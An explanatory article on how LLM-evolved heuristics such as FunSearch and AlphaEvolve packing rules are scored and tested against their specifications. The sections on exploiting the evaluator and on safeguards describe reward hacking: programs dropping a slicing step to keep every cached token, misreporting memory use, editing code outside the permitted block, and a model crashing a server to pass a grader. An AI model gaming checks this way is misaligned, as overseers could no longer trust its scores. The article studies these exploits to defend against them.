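# Testing LLM-Evolved Heuristics Against Their Specification with Adversarial Inputs

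## How LLM-evolved heuristics are written and scored

A heuristic is a fast algorithm that gives a usable answer without guaranteeing the best one. Heuristics are used to assign jobs to servers, route network traffic and plan the walks of warehouse pickers. Engineers wrote most of them by hand until about 2023, when researchers began using large language models (LLMs) to write them. The LLM repeatedly rewrites a program, an automatic score ranks the versions, and the best-scoring ones go on to the next round. A program produced this way is called an evolved heuristic. Testing it with adversarial inputs means searching for inputs on which it does badly and comparing the results with what the people who asked for the program wanted.

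Bin packing, the standard example, shows why people accept solutions that may not be optimal. The task is to fit items of various sizes into as few equal-sized bins as possible. In a data centre, the items are jobs and the bins are machines. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method always finds the optimum and stays fast as the number of items grows. Many users also face the online version, in which they must place each item as it arrives, without knowing what comes next.

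Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* that an exact method sometimes exists but takes too long at the size an operator needs. One of their cases is demand pinning, a heuristic that Microsoft runs on its wide-area network. It sends every small traffic demand down its shortest path and leaves only the large demands to a slower optimiser. Since many demands are small, the optimiser has far less to do. Namvar, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Heuristic Design for Network Operations*, describe heuristics as fast solutions that lack formal performance guarantees. Heuristics usually do give up such guarantees for speed, although mathematicians have proved bounds for some of them.

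### First-fit on four items

First-fit is about the simplest packing heuristic. It takes items in order of arrival and puts each into the first bin that has room, opening a new bin if none does. *Towards Safer Heuristics With XPlain* (Karimi, Pirelli and colleagues, 2024) gives a four-item example in which first-fit goes wrong. The items measure 1%, 49%, 51% and 51% of a bin and arrive in that order.

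| Arriving item | What first-fit does | Bin contents afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Opens bin 1 | 1% |
| 49% | Uses bin 1, which has 99% free | 50% |
| 51% | Finds only 50% free in bin 1, opens bin 2 | 50%, 51% |
| 51% | Finds 50% free in bin 1 and 49% in bin 2, opens bin 3 | 50%, 51%, 51% |

First-fit uses three bins, but the items fit in two. The 49% item and one 51% item fill a bin exactly, and the other 51% item shares the second bin with the 1% item. Two is the minimum, since the sizes add up to 152%. First-fit goes wrong at the second placement, when it puts the 49% item in the same bin as the 1% item and leaves a space one percentage point too small for either 51% item.

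An instance is one concrete input to a heuristic, here the list of four sizes in its order. The gap is how much worse the heuristic's result is than a reference result on the same instance. With the optimum as the reference, the gap here is one bin, or 50% of the optimum. (Other references are possible, such as an older program.) Namyar and colleagues write the gap as H′(I) − H(I), where I is the instance, H the heuristic and H′ the reference. That form suits quantities that should be large, such as traffic carried. For bins, where fewer is better, the sign flips:

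gap(I) = bins that the heuristic uses on I − bins that the optimum uses on I

The order of arrival matters as well as the sizes. Because the two large items are identical, the four items can arrive in twelve distinguishable orders. First-fit needs a third bin only in the two orders where both small items come before either large one, and it matches the optimum in the other ten. If all twelve orders are equally likely, the average gap is 2/12, or a sixth of a bin. The worst-case gap, the largest over all permitted instances, is one bin.

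Calculating the average gap requires knowing how likely each instance is, while calculating the worst case requires only the set of permitted instances. If the workload changes so that small jobs always arrive first, the average gap on these four items rises from a sixth of a bin to a whole bin, even though the program and the worst case are unchanged.

On larger problems, the two measures can rate the same algorithm very differently. First-fit decreasing sorts the items from largest to smallest before applying first-fit, which fixes the problem in the example above. *Distributional Analysis* (2020) summarizes what has been proved about it. It never uses more than 11/9 times the optimal number of bins, about 22% extra, plus a fixed number of bins, and there are arbitrarily large inputs on which it reaches that 11/9 ratio. But if item sizes are independent and uniformly random between zero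 and a full bin, the percentage of extra bins almost certainly approaches zero as the number of items grows. An engineer who tested only on such random inputs would have little reason to suspect the 22%.

### The evolution loop

The loop in its present form goes back to FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system presented in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). Evolving programs is an older idea, called genetic programming, but it required people to define by hand what changes the search could make. An LLM trained on vast amounts of code can propose sensible changes without such a list. For online bin packing, FunSearch works as follows.

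1. A person supplies a seed program and an evaluator, the code that runs a candidate program on instances and returns its score. The seed here was best-fit, a relative of first-fit that puts each item into the fullest bin that can still hold it. Most of the program stays fixed. Only one short function evolves, which takes an item and the free space in every bin and returns a priority for each bin. The fixed part then uses the bin with the highest priority.
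2. The system draws two programs from its database, favouring those with high scores, and places them in a prompt with the weaker one first. Below them it adds the header of a third version with no body. The LLM writes the body.
3. The evaluator runs the new program on the scoring set, the instances set aside for this purpose. A program that exceeds its time or memory limit, or returns an invalid packing, drops out.
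4. The evaluator combines the results on the separate instances into one number, for example their mean. In bin packing the measure is the share of bins used beyond a lower bound, a quickly computed number that no packing can beat.
5. Surviving programs enter the database, which consists of separate populations known as islands. Every four hours the system wipes the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from a top program on a surviving island. This keeps the search from settling too early on one idea.
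6. The system returns to step 2. The published results took on the order of a million LLM samples.

The evolved heuristic used 5.30% more bins than the lower bound on OR1, a standard benchmark set, compared with 5.81% for best-fit. On instances of 100,000 items drawn from a Weibull distribution, which is skewed and resembles many real scheduling loads, it used 0.03% more bins than the lower bound, compared with 3.79% for best-fit.

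One of the evolved rules shows how closely the loop fits a program to its scoring set. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) reports that FunSearch evolved it on 20 random instances generated with the same parameters as OR1, where bins hold 150 units and items measure between 20 and 100. The rule is a series of if-statements about the space that would remain after placing the item. It first tries to find a tight fit. If there is none, it takes the first bin that would have more than 21 units left, and it never chooses a bin that would have between 7 and 21 left. This makes sense for those instances, since no item is small enough to use a leftover of less than 20 units. But the loop did not reward thresholds that would suit other item sizes.

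### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

*Evolution of Heuristics* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) introduced EoH, a method that runs the loop with much less computation. Each candidate consists of code and a "thought", which describes the idea behind the code in a few plain sentences. The LLM produces new candidates from five kinds of prompt. With two of them, it writes a new design, either as different as possible from existing ones or built on an idea that several of them share. With the other three, it improves one program, changes its parameters or removes redundant parts. In the bin-packing run, EoH used each kind of prompt 20 times per generation and kept the 20 best programs, old or new, for the next. After 20 generations and 2,000 LLM queries, the average score on the five instances used for scoring had risen from 0.962 to 0.993, where 1 would mean matching the lower bound.

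Liu and colleagues also measured how much evolution helps. They asked GPT-3.5 for heuristics 10,000 times without evolution, and the results averaged 2.44% excess bins over three runs. EoH, using the same model and a fifth of the queries, averaged 0.66%. A good part of the quality therefore comes from repeated selection rather than the model's first ideas, which makes it more important what selection rewards. The number of LLM calls needed has kept falling since, and *X-evolve* (2025) reports packing results comparable to FunSearch's with about 100.

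FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines or so. Its successor at Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve, edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language and can optimize several metrics at once (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Evaluation may take hours, so new programs usually run on small, easy tests first and move on to slower ones only if they do well. A user can also have a second LLM grade qualities that are hard to put into code, such as simplicity.

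Its best-known heuristic runs in Google's data centres, where a system named Borg assigns jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory but still has processor time free can take no more jobs, and the free part is stranded. Novikov and colleagues treated the task as bin packing with two dimensions, processor (CPU) and memory. For each machine that could take a job, let c be the share of its free CPU that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The evolved rule is then a single line:

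score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg picks the machine with the highest score. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule favours machines on which the job would take the same fraction of the free CPUs and the free memory. For a job that needs 2 CPUs and 4 GB of memory, a machine with 8 CPUs and 16 GB free has c and m both equal to 0.25 and a score of −2.5. A machine with 4 CPUs and 40 GB free has c = 0.5, m = 0.1 and a score of −5.8. The job goes to the first machine, because placing it on the second would leave 36 GB of memory free with only 2 CPUs.

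AlphaEvolve scored candidates for this rule in a simulator fed with historical snapshots of Google's workloads. The team then tested the winner on more recent workloads that the loop had never used, and rolled it out to the whole fleet. It recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, capacity that would otherwise be stranded. The rule cannot send a job to a machine that can't run it, because Borg filters out those machines first. This is about as careful as published deployments get. However, the held-out workloads came from the same fleet as the scoring set, and the 0.7% average doesn't show how the rule behaves on an unusual day.

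Google has offered AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers since July 2026. Customers supply a seed program and an evaluator, as in FunSearch, and run the evaluator on their own machines. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) lists early users. The logistics company FM Logistic shortened its warehouse routes by 10.4%, starting from a routing method it had already optimised heavily. The retailer Coolblue improved its sales forecasts by over 5%. Its score covered both the next week and the next four weeks, with an extra penalty for forecasting too little. Somebody at Coolblue had to know that running out of stock is worse than overstocking and write that into the evaluator. Open-source versions of the loop include OpenEvolve, and Namvar and colleagues built one on FunSearch's design to evolve part of a 5G signal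 decoder.

### What selection depends on

The quality of the evolved program therefore depends mostly on the evaluator. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) warns that the search will exploit anything the evaluator fails to measure, for instance by producing fast code that is subtly wrong in ways the tests miss. An evaluator can also measure the right quantity on too few inputs. Whether a program survives depends on its score, which depends only on the instances in the scoring set. Two programs that give the same results on those instances therefore get the same score, however differently they behave on other instances.

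Suppose the scoring set for the four-item packing example consists of five arrival orders, each drawn at random. With probability (5/6)⁵, about 40%, it includes neither of the two bad orders. First-fit then earns a perfect score, and a rewrite that fixed its flaw would score no higher. In practice, bad instances are often much rarer than one in six. If one instance in a thousand is bad, a random scoring set of 20 contains none 98% of the time.

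A larger scoring set is less likely to miss inputs on which a program fails, but averaging the scores can still hide those failures. Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* that, in FunSearch and similar methods, strong results on most inputs can mask poor ones on rare but critical inputs. For example, suppose one program wastes 1% of bins on every instance, while another wastes 0.5% on 999 instances and 50% on the thousandth. The second averages about 0.55%, so a loop that selects by mean score keeps it and drops the first.

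## What an evolved program is checked against

A tester needs a standard for judging whether a program is faulty, and the evaluator's score is a poor one if the evaluator itself may be wrong. It helps to distinguish the evaluator from the intent and the specification. The intent is what the people who asked for the program want it to do, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The specification is the written statement of what the program must do, in words, code or logic.

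*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Each experiment starts from three separate inputs: a problem statement in plain language, an initial program and an evaluation function. The mathematicians did not expect to get these right on the first try, and they rarely ran just one experiment on a problem. They looked at the results, realised what they had left out, and changed the set-up. Because intent can change in this way, a specification written on the first day may no longer describe what its author wants.

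### Where intent, specification and evaluator come apart

Suppose a data centre's specification requires a program to place all jobs on as few machines as possible without exceeding any machine's memory. Two of the jobs are copies of one database, kept so that one survives if a machine fails. A program that puts both copies on the same machine can still meet the specification, even though a single failure would then stop both. No test against the specification can reveal this problem, so someone has to notice the missing rule and add it.

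An evaluator can also fail to enforce a rule that the specification contains. *Vulcan* (Dwivedula, Saxena et al., 2025) used an LLM to evolve cache eviction heuristics, which decide what to remove from a full cache, and scored them in a simulator. The simulator's rules require each heuristic to report how many bytes of bookkeeping data it stores per object, since those bytes use up cache space, but the simulator did not check this number. Several heuristics, including the best-scoring one, reported 16 bytes while allocating up to 40. The simulator then let in more objects than the cache could hold, which raised the share of requests served from the cache. In a second experiment, one heuristic contained a bug that frees the same memory twice, but the evaluator never ran the function with the bug and so did not detect it.

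The third kind of mismatch is between a program's description and its code. While a language model answers a prompt, it stores data about every token (a word or part of a word) in memory called the KV cache. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to write rules for discarding most of that data. Each program contained a function, `select_tokens_to_keep`, which should return the positions of the k most important tokens. It rearranged all the positions so that the best k came last, then cut off the rest with `[-k:]`.

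In two of four runs, an LLM edit dropped that expression. With five tokens and room for two, the edited function returns all five positions, although its name implies that it selects among them. The two programs therefore discarded nothing and scored 95.6, the same as the model with its full cache. After Poudel and colleagues restored the expression, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0 with 88% of the cache discarded, while the best policy in the study scored 84.6.

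Longer descriptions are no safer, so a tester should treat them as claims to check too. In the EoH method of Liu and colleagues, the LLM writes the plain-language "thought" before the code, so the thought is a plan. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Comprehensive Exploration in LLM-Based Automatic Heuristic Design* (2025) has the LLM describe the code again after writing it, because the original idea does not fully represent what the code does. In the system from *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (2026), an LLM reads the finished code and judges whether it follows the assigned idea (yes, partial or no), regardless of its score. Without that step, the system might drop a good idea because a program that never implemented it scored badly. GPT-5.5 still strayed from the assigned idea, though less often than smaller open-weight models did.

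### Four kinds of reference

Karimi and colleagues point out that a heuristic's results are only better or worse, unlike most synthesized programs, which are either correct or incorrect, and that someone must decide which inputs matter and whether to judge by the average or the worst case. The tester also has to choose a reference to compare each output with, and there are four main kinds.

The least demanding is a validity rule. The program must finish without crashing, and its output must break no constraint. For packing, the rule is:

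every item is in exactly one bin, and in every bin the sum of item sizes ≤ bin size

The validity rule for eviction policies that pick single tokens is just as short. The policy must return exactly k distinct positions, all within the prompt. Poudel and colleagues tightened their evaluator to enforce this rule after the incident. A program that breaks it now counts as invalid instead of receiving a score, so a program can no longer win by keeping every token. Validity is usually easy to check and leaves little room for dispute. But a validity check doesn't measure quality, so a bin-packing program that opens a new bin for every item passes.

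The optimum is the most demanding reference:

gap(I) = optimal value on I − heuristic's value on I

As before, the sign flips for quantities that should be small, such as the number of bins. This comparison catches any loss in the measured quantity, even one that every known program shares. But the optimum often takes too long to compute, and the lower bounds that evaluators use instead can mislead. For example, three items that each fill 51% of a bin have a total size of 1.53 bins, which gives a lower bound of two bins. No two of the items fit together, so the optimum is three bins, and an optimal packing seems to waste one when compared with the bound. The gap also reflects only the measured quantity, so a program that packs optimally but takes an hour per item has a gap of zero.

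A tester who cannot compute the optimum can often run the earlier program instead:

failure on I if the new program's result on I is worse than the old program's result on I

*AIChilles* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the new program is worse than the earlier one in quality, crashes, running time or memory. The method works on problems of any size that both programs can handle. It misses every weakness the new program inherited, and it can flag a reasonable tradeoff, such as a slightly worse result on one instance in exchange for better results on 999 others.

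The last kind is a stated property that must hold on every instance:

for every permitted I, property(I, output on I) is true

One useful property for packing is that at most one bin is half full or less. First-fit always has this property, because if two bins were that empty, it would have put the later bin's items in the earlier one. Any program with the property uses at most twice the optimal number of bins, which holds even when the optimum is unknown. If a program uses n bins and n − 1 of them are more than half full, the total size of the items is more than (n − 1)/2. The optimal number of bins is at least that total size, so n is at most twice the optimum.

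A single violation refutes a property, but showing that a property holds for all instances normally takes a proof. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) returns such violations to the LLM. A tester can also check the wrong property. For example, FunSearch selected a rule for the OR1 instances that passes over some bins that have room. A tester who required programs never to open a new bin while an open one has room would reject that rule.

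For the four items from the earlier example (1%, 49%, 51% and 51%), the same output gets different verdicts depending on the reference it is checked against. The old program here is first-fit, which uses three bins.

| Packing | Valid? | Gap to the optimum of 2 | Compared with first-fit | At most one bin half full or less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four items in one bin | No | −1 | 2 bins fewer | Yes |
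| One bin per item | Yes | 2 | 1 bin more | No |
| 1% + 49%, 51%, 51% | Yes | 1 | Equal | Yes |
| 49% + 51%, 1% + 51% | Yes | 0 | 1 bin fewer | Yes |

The first packing looks excellent by every measure except validity. Its negative gap is also a warning, because no valid packing can beat the optimum. The third is first-fit's own packing, and its flaw shows up only in the comparison with the optimum. Using best-fit as the old program would not reveal the flaw, because best-fit makes the same mistake on these items.

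### Loss that no program can avoid

A large gap proves that a better packing existed, but not that an online program could reliably have found it, because an online program has to place each item before the next one arrives. Suppose the first two items take up 1% and 49% of a bin. If the program puts them in the same bin and two 51% items follow, it uses three bins where two would do. If it puts them in separate bins and nothing follows, it uses two bins where one would do. Every online program therefore uses one more bin than the optimum on at least one of these two inputs.

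The loss grows with longer inputs. *Online bin packing of squares and cubes* (2021) recounts Andrew Yao's proof that no online algorithm can guarantee a ratio of bins used to the optimum below 1.5. His argument works even with the 150-unit bins and 20- to 100-unit items of FunSearch's OR1 instances. The items arrive in batches, first 600 of 22 units, then 600 of 51 units, then 600 of 76 units, and the input may end after any batch.

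| Input ends after | Best packing | Optimal number of bins |
|---|---|---|
| The 22-unit items | Six per bin | 100 |
| The 51-unit items | Two of each size per bin | 300 |
| The 76-unit items | One of each size per bin | 600 |

The optimal numbers add up to 1,000. The numbers of bins that an online program has in use at the same three moments add up to at least 1,500. This follows from weighting the items. If each 22-unit item has a weight of ½ and every other item a weight of 1, the total weight is 1,500. A bin that the program opens during the first batch counts three times in its sum and can hold a weight of at most 3. A bin opened during the second batch counts twice and can hold at most 2, and one opened during the third counts once and can hold at most 1. No bin holds more weight than the number of times it counts, so the sum is at least the total weight. At one or more of the three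 moments, the program is therefore using at least 50% more bins than the optimum.

FunSearch's evolved heuristic averaged 5.30% above the lower bound on the random inputs in OR1. Its excess on the worst sequence that such item sizes allow is much larger, and no rewrite of the program will bring it below 50%.

For items of any size, researchers state the worst case as an asymptotic competitive ratio. It is the smallest R for which

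bins used ≤ R × optimal bins + a constant

holds on every input. First-fit's ratio is 1.7. *A new lower bound for classic online bin packing* (2018) contains the proof that no online algorithm can have a ratio below about 1.54278. From the other side, Balogh, Békési and colleagues (2017), in *A new and improved algorithm for online bin packing*, presented an algorithm called Advanced Harmonic with a ratio of at most 1.57829. In October 2026, Martin (2026), in *Tightening the Online Bin Packing Gap from Both Sides*, retuned it and certified 1.5782147, the first improvement since 2018. Leaving the constant aside, for every 1,000 bins in the optimum the worst-case excess is 700 bins for first-fit and at most 578 for the retuned algorithm, and no online algorithm can guarantee less than about 543. Whether any program can get below 578 is an open question.

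This limits what a specification may demand. No online packing program can meet the requirement "never more than 10% above the optimum", so a tester would find violations in every new version and the repairs would never end. "At most 1.6 times the optimum plus a stated constant" is attainable if the constant is large enough, because Advanced Harmonic achieves it. If an evolved program keeps exceeding that level as inputs grow, its worst case is worse than it has to be. The attainable level also depends on which instances are permitted. The 2018 proof uses items of about a forty-ninth of a bin and smaller, which the OR1 range excludes, so the bound of 1.54278 does not automatically carry over to that range, although the bound of 1.5 does.

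Some loss is avoidable in principle, but avoiding it would take too much computation. Karimi and colleagues note that for many NP-hard problems there may be no fast heuristic that does well on every input. Microsoft deployed demand pinning even though it does badly when a few large traffic demands share bottlenecks with many small ones. Such demands are uncommon, but they can degrade performance by 30%. If an operator weighed that risk and accepted it for the speed, the loss is part of a deliberate choice, but it may well be a departure from intent if the operator had never heard of the risk.

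### How evolved programs exploit the evaluator

The evaluator flaws described so far are accidental, but they still affect which edits survive selection. An edit that raises the score through a flaw survives just as well as a real improvement, and often better, because real improvements tend to be small. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen even when no edit is aimed at the flaw.

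Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and observed a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was what they call a leaky verifier. For example, a function may be required never to be negative, but if the evaluator checks it at only a finite number of points, a function that dips below zero between them still passes. On one problem they let AlphaEvolve propose arbitrary functions and scored them by numerical integration, which estimates an area from samples. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function for which the estimate was wrong and the score impossibly high. If they tried again, they would allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, whose areas are easy to compute exactly.

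Code can pass a check without meeting the specification in even more ways than a function can. One of the mathematicians in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues received a program that defined its own list type and changed the meaning of "length". An evaluator that checks the length of such a list gets whatever number the program's code returns.

*Reward hacking prevention*, Google Cloud's guidance for AlphaEvolve customers, lists three risks. The search may raise one part of a weighted score and neglect the others. It may break a constraint because the penalty is smaller than the gain. And it may find cases that produce falsely high scores, for instance through rounding errors or leaked test data. For the second risk, suppose the score is minus the number of bins, minus w for each overfull bin. On the four items, first-fit scores −3. A program that puts the first three items into one bin,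 filling it to 101%, scores −2 − w, so it beats first-fit when w = 0.5 but not when w = 10. Google recommends a much larger penalty and, if that fails, an explicit instruction that solutions violating the constraint are invalid regardless of score.

A companion page, Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, nevertheless advises customers to express even hard constraints as graded penalties, because a plain pass or fail gives the search little information about which failing programs are closer to passing. One of the mathematicians also wanted partial credit for constructions that almost worked, but warned that in such problems the 99% case is very different from the 100% case. Partial credit is a sensible way to guide the search, but it makes the evaluator deliberately depart from the specification, so the winning program still needs a strict validity check before anyone uses it.

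Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, defined cheating in 2025 without reference to motive. Under their definition, an AI model cheats on an evaluation when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. In one of their examples, models had to exploit a particular vulnerability in a server but instead crashed the server by overloading it, and the automatic grader accepted this. According to NIST's background page, the evaluator's intent is what matters for the measurement, not whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better. The definition was written for tests of AI models, but it also suits evolved programs well. Whether or not the LLM dropped `[-k:]` by mistake, the score of 95.6 did not measure how well the program chose tokens.

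### Safeguards and what gets past them

One exploit can ruin a whole run. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a program with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents, so that later programs inherit the exploit. Something similar happened in a longer run by Poudel and colleagues. At iteration 1,073, the best program was a genuine policy that scored 90.7. By iteration 1,264, an edit had removed `[-k:]` again, and the result ranked first with 95.6. This time the function was outside the part of the file that the LLM was supposed to edit. OpenEvolve did not enforce that boundary or mention it in its default prompt.

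Google Cloud recommends the six safeguards in the left-hand column below. Each closes a real loophole, and each has limits.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Reject code that uses risky functions such as `eval` or `exec` | Code that uses them to interfere with the evaluator | Exploits written in ordinary code |
| Check that code outside the editable block is unchanged | Edits like the one found at iteration 1,264 | The same edit inside the editable block |
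| Run the program twice on the same input | Scores that depend on luck | Exploits that give the same result every time |
| Flag programs that finish in microseconds | Many hard-coded answers | Hard-coded answers in slower programs |
| Keep the scoring code where the LLM cannot see it | Exploits based on reading that code | Exploits that the search finds by trial and error |
| Validate the winner on held-out data | Programs that fit only the scoring set | Evaluator flaws that work on any data |

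Held-out data, the standard remedy for misleading scores, does not help with the last row. A policy that discards nothing will match the full cache on any data if the same flawed evaluator scores it. The remedy is a validity rule or an evaluator that takes its own measurements. In *Progress over Points* (2025), which deals with programs that train language models, the evaluator inserts its own data and error measure at run time, overriding whatever the program contains.

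Another approach is to limit what the LLM can write. Dwivedula and colleagues tried a narrow interface in which a standard rule picked eight objects and the evolved function only chose which of them to evict. The function could not touch the simulator, and the violations disappeared. But most of the benefit was lost too, since the best such heuristic was barely better than LRU, which evicts whatever has gone unused longest. Their final system gives the LLM more information to work with but confines it to a restricted language that prevents crashes, memory errors and endless loops. It doesn't prevent poor eviction decisions.

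Reviewers can look for exploits that nobody anticipated. The system in *Effective Harness Engineering* has a second AI agent read each candidate's code and bars suspected hacks from becoming parents. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming tasks, combines held-out tests, LLM judges, a check for edited test files and human review, and finds that the automated methods suit different purposes. Review before a run also helps, but hacks remained common in the mathematicians' version of AlphaEvolve even though an agent checked each set-up for known loopholes. One participant said that when a run seemed to be going well, it was often cheating.

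A program that exploits nothing can pass all of these checks and still perform badly on inputs unlike those it was evolved on. FunSearch's rule for OR1 consists of ordinary if-statements, is deterministic and never overfills a bin. But the loop fitted the rule's thresholds to items of at least 20 units, so the rule may pack badly if items of 5 units start to arrive. Neither the six safeguards nor a reviewer looking for tricks would have detected this risk.

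## How evolved programs behave outside their scoring set

FunSearch's rule for OR1 packs badly when small items arrive. Thirty items of 5 units fill a 150-unit bin exactly, and best-fit packs them that way. The evolved rule opens a new bin after 25 items, because a 26th would leave 20 units free and the rule never leaves between 7 and 21. For 3,000 such items, it uses 120 bins, while best-fit uses 100.

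To find failures like this, some researchers run evolved programs on large collections of existing benchmarks. Others search for inputs on which a particular program does badly, which can reveal cases no benchmark contains.

### What FunSearch's packing rules do

Julien Herrmann and Guillaume Pallez found in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* that the OR1 rule uses about 2% fewer bins than best-fit on instances with 500 items. The gain comes from keeping bins open for later items.

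The strategy helps only if enough items arrive later. On inputs of fewer than about 90 items, best-fit does better on average, because the rule is still holding bins open when the input ends. FunSearch's 20 scoring instances had 120 items each. The loop therefore fitted the rule to input length as well as to the smallest item size, and the code has no comment or check for either assumption.

Both thresholds depend on the smallest item size. *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) gives a rule for item sizes spread uniformly between x and y. A fit counts as tight if it leaves at most x/3 of free space, and any other fit must leave more than x + 1. For x = 20, the thresholds are roughly 7 and 21, the values FunSearch reached by trial and error.

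FunSearch's rule for Weibull-distributed items is much harder to read. It computes a score for each bin from the item size and the free space, then subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list. Herrmann and Pallez could not work out the rule's behaviour from the code, so they ran it on 50,000 items and compared each decision with that of worst-fit, which puts an item into the emptiest open bin. They found that the rule chooses a bin the item fills exactly, if there is one. Otherwise it usually picks the emptiest open bin that would have more than about 20 units left, and if there is none, it opens a new bin. The number 20 appears nowhere in the code, so a reviewer who only read the program would have missed the assumption about small items.

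### Ten packing heuristics on 6,064 instances

Their developers had tested these rules on instances much like those used in evolution. Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) ran a far wider test in *Beyond the Hype*. They took three heuristics from FunSearch and two from Liu and colleagues. One of the latter two was made with the full EoH method, and the other, called EoC, was made by evolving code without the plain-language "thoughts". They compared these with five hand-made heuristics: first-fit, best-fit, worst-fit, next-fit (which keeps only one bin open) and almost-worst-fit (which tries the second-emptiest bin first).

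The 6,064 instances came from 12 datasets, with bin capacities from 50 to 1.5 million units. Sim and colleagues left out two standard datasets because the evolution loops had used instances from the same distributions. They shuffled the items in many of the other datasets, which were built for offline packing and list items in an order that already gives an optimal packing. Their main measure was the average percentage of bins used above the lower bound. They also counted how often each of the ten heuristics used the fewest bins, with ties counting as wins.

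| Heuristic | Result by average excess bins |
|---|---|
| Best-fit | First overall, best or tied on 10 of 12 datasets |
| FunSearch's OR1 rule | Second overall, tied for best on one dataset |
| EoC | Fourth overall, best on the one Weibull dataset |
| Another FunSearch rule evolved for OR1 | Best on one dataset, but near the bottom overall |
| EoH | Never best and never worst |
| FunSearch's Weibull rule | Last on every dataset |

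The Weibull rule averaged 113% more bins than the lower bound, compared with 5.85% for best-fit. On Weibull instances with 10,000 items, however, the same rule averaged only 0.37% more than the bound, compared with 4.00% for best-fit. Testing on held-out instances from this familiar distribution had therefore not revealed the problem.

The OR1 rule held up much better, probably because its thresholds are absolute numbers. In a bin of 150 units, avoiding gaps of 7 to 21 units can waste a sixth of the space, as it did with the 5-unit items, but in a bin of 10,000 units it wastes about 0.2% at most. In bins that large, the rule behaves almost like first-fit with a preference for near-perfect fits, which is a sound general heuristic.

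Sim and colleagues also tested whether better constants would help by running an automatic tuner on five of the programs, with five new instances per program from the distribution on which it had evolved. Across the whole benchmark suite, average excess changed by at most 2.5% of its value. They conclude that the heuristics are too specialised for tuning to fix them. That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because the tuner used only instances from the original distributions and so wasn't selecting constants to suit others. Five instances were evidently too few even to tune for the original distributions. On OR4, a benchmark with the same item sizes as OR1, tuning raised the OR1 rule's excess from 2.47% to 5.16%, slightly worse than best-fit.

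Herrmann and Pallez reduced the evolved rules to one template with two thresholds. The template uses best-fit when an item fits tightly, and otherwise applies a standard heuristic to the bins that would still have enough room afterward. They chose the thresholds and the standard heuristic separately for each distribution they tried. The best version beat best-fit and all the evolved rules every time, and the search took minutes on a laptop. So the idea behind the evolved rules, but not their constants, carries over to other item sizes, provided that many items arrive and few are very small.

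The overall ranking in *Beyond the Hype* gives every dataset the same weight, so 10 instances from one set count as much as 3,840 from another. The ranking is a reasonable guide for someone who doesn't know what kind of items will arrive. A user whose items follow the Weibull distribution that the specialised rule is suited to should still choose that rule.

### A map of where each heuristic wins

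For each heuristic, Sim and colleagues also tried to create 100 instances on which it used fewer bins than all nine others. An evolutionary algorithm drew item sizes between 20 and 100 and rearranged the items until the chosen heuristic used the fewest bins. It succeeded for every heuristic except next-fit, producing 900 instances in total.

The researchers mapped the instances by treating each one as a time series, computing 209 features of the sequence, keeping the ten most useful and projecting the result onto a plane. Instances where LLM-generated heuristics performed best lay mostly apart from those where hand-made ones did, with some overlap in the middle. The two OR1 rules performed best in the same region as best-fit, while each of the three heuristics evolved on Weibull instances performed best in its own small area. Some of this separation comes from the projection method, which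 looks for axes along which performance changes steadily.

In a simpler check that needs no map, Sim and colleagues measured how close each heuristic came to the winner on 800 instances that other heuristics had won. The two OR1 rules came within 1% of the winning number of bins on 20% and 28% of these instances, and best-fit did so on 12%. On the benchmark datasets, best-fit did better, at 40% against 30% and 27% for the two rules. The ranking probably reversed because all the created instances have items between 20 and 100 units, the range on which the OR1 rules evolved. The rules cope well with strange orders of familiar sizes but less well with unfamiliar sizes, so a tester who only reshuffled OR1 items would miss their main weakness.

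### Other problems and stronger models

Performance doesn't always drop so much on unfamiliar inputs. *A2DEPT* (2026) evolved solvers for a vehicle-routing problem in which customers must be visited within set times. A solver evolved on clustered customers had an average gap of 23% on clustered customers, 33% on randomly scattered ones and 29% on mixtures of the two. Gaps on other distributions generally stayed within about 1.5 times the gap on the distribution used for evolution. A2DEPT evolves complete solvers instead of a single scoring function, which may make its programs less dependent on particular constants. But a solver that starts with a 23% gap also has much less of an advantage to lose than a packing rule that starts at 0.37%.

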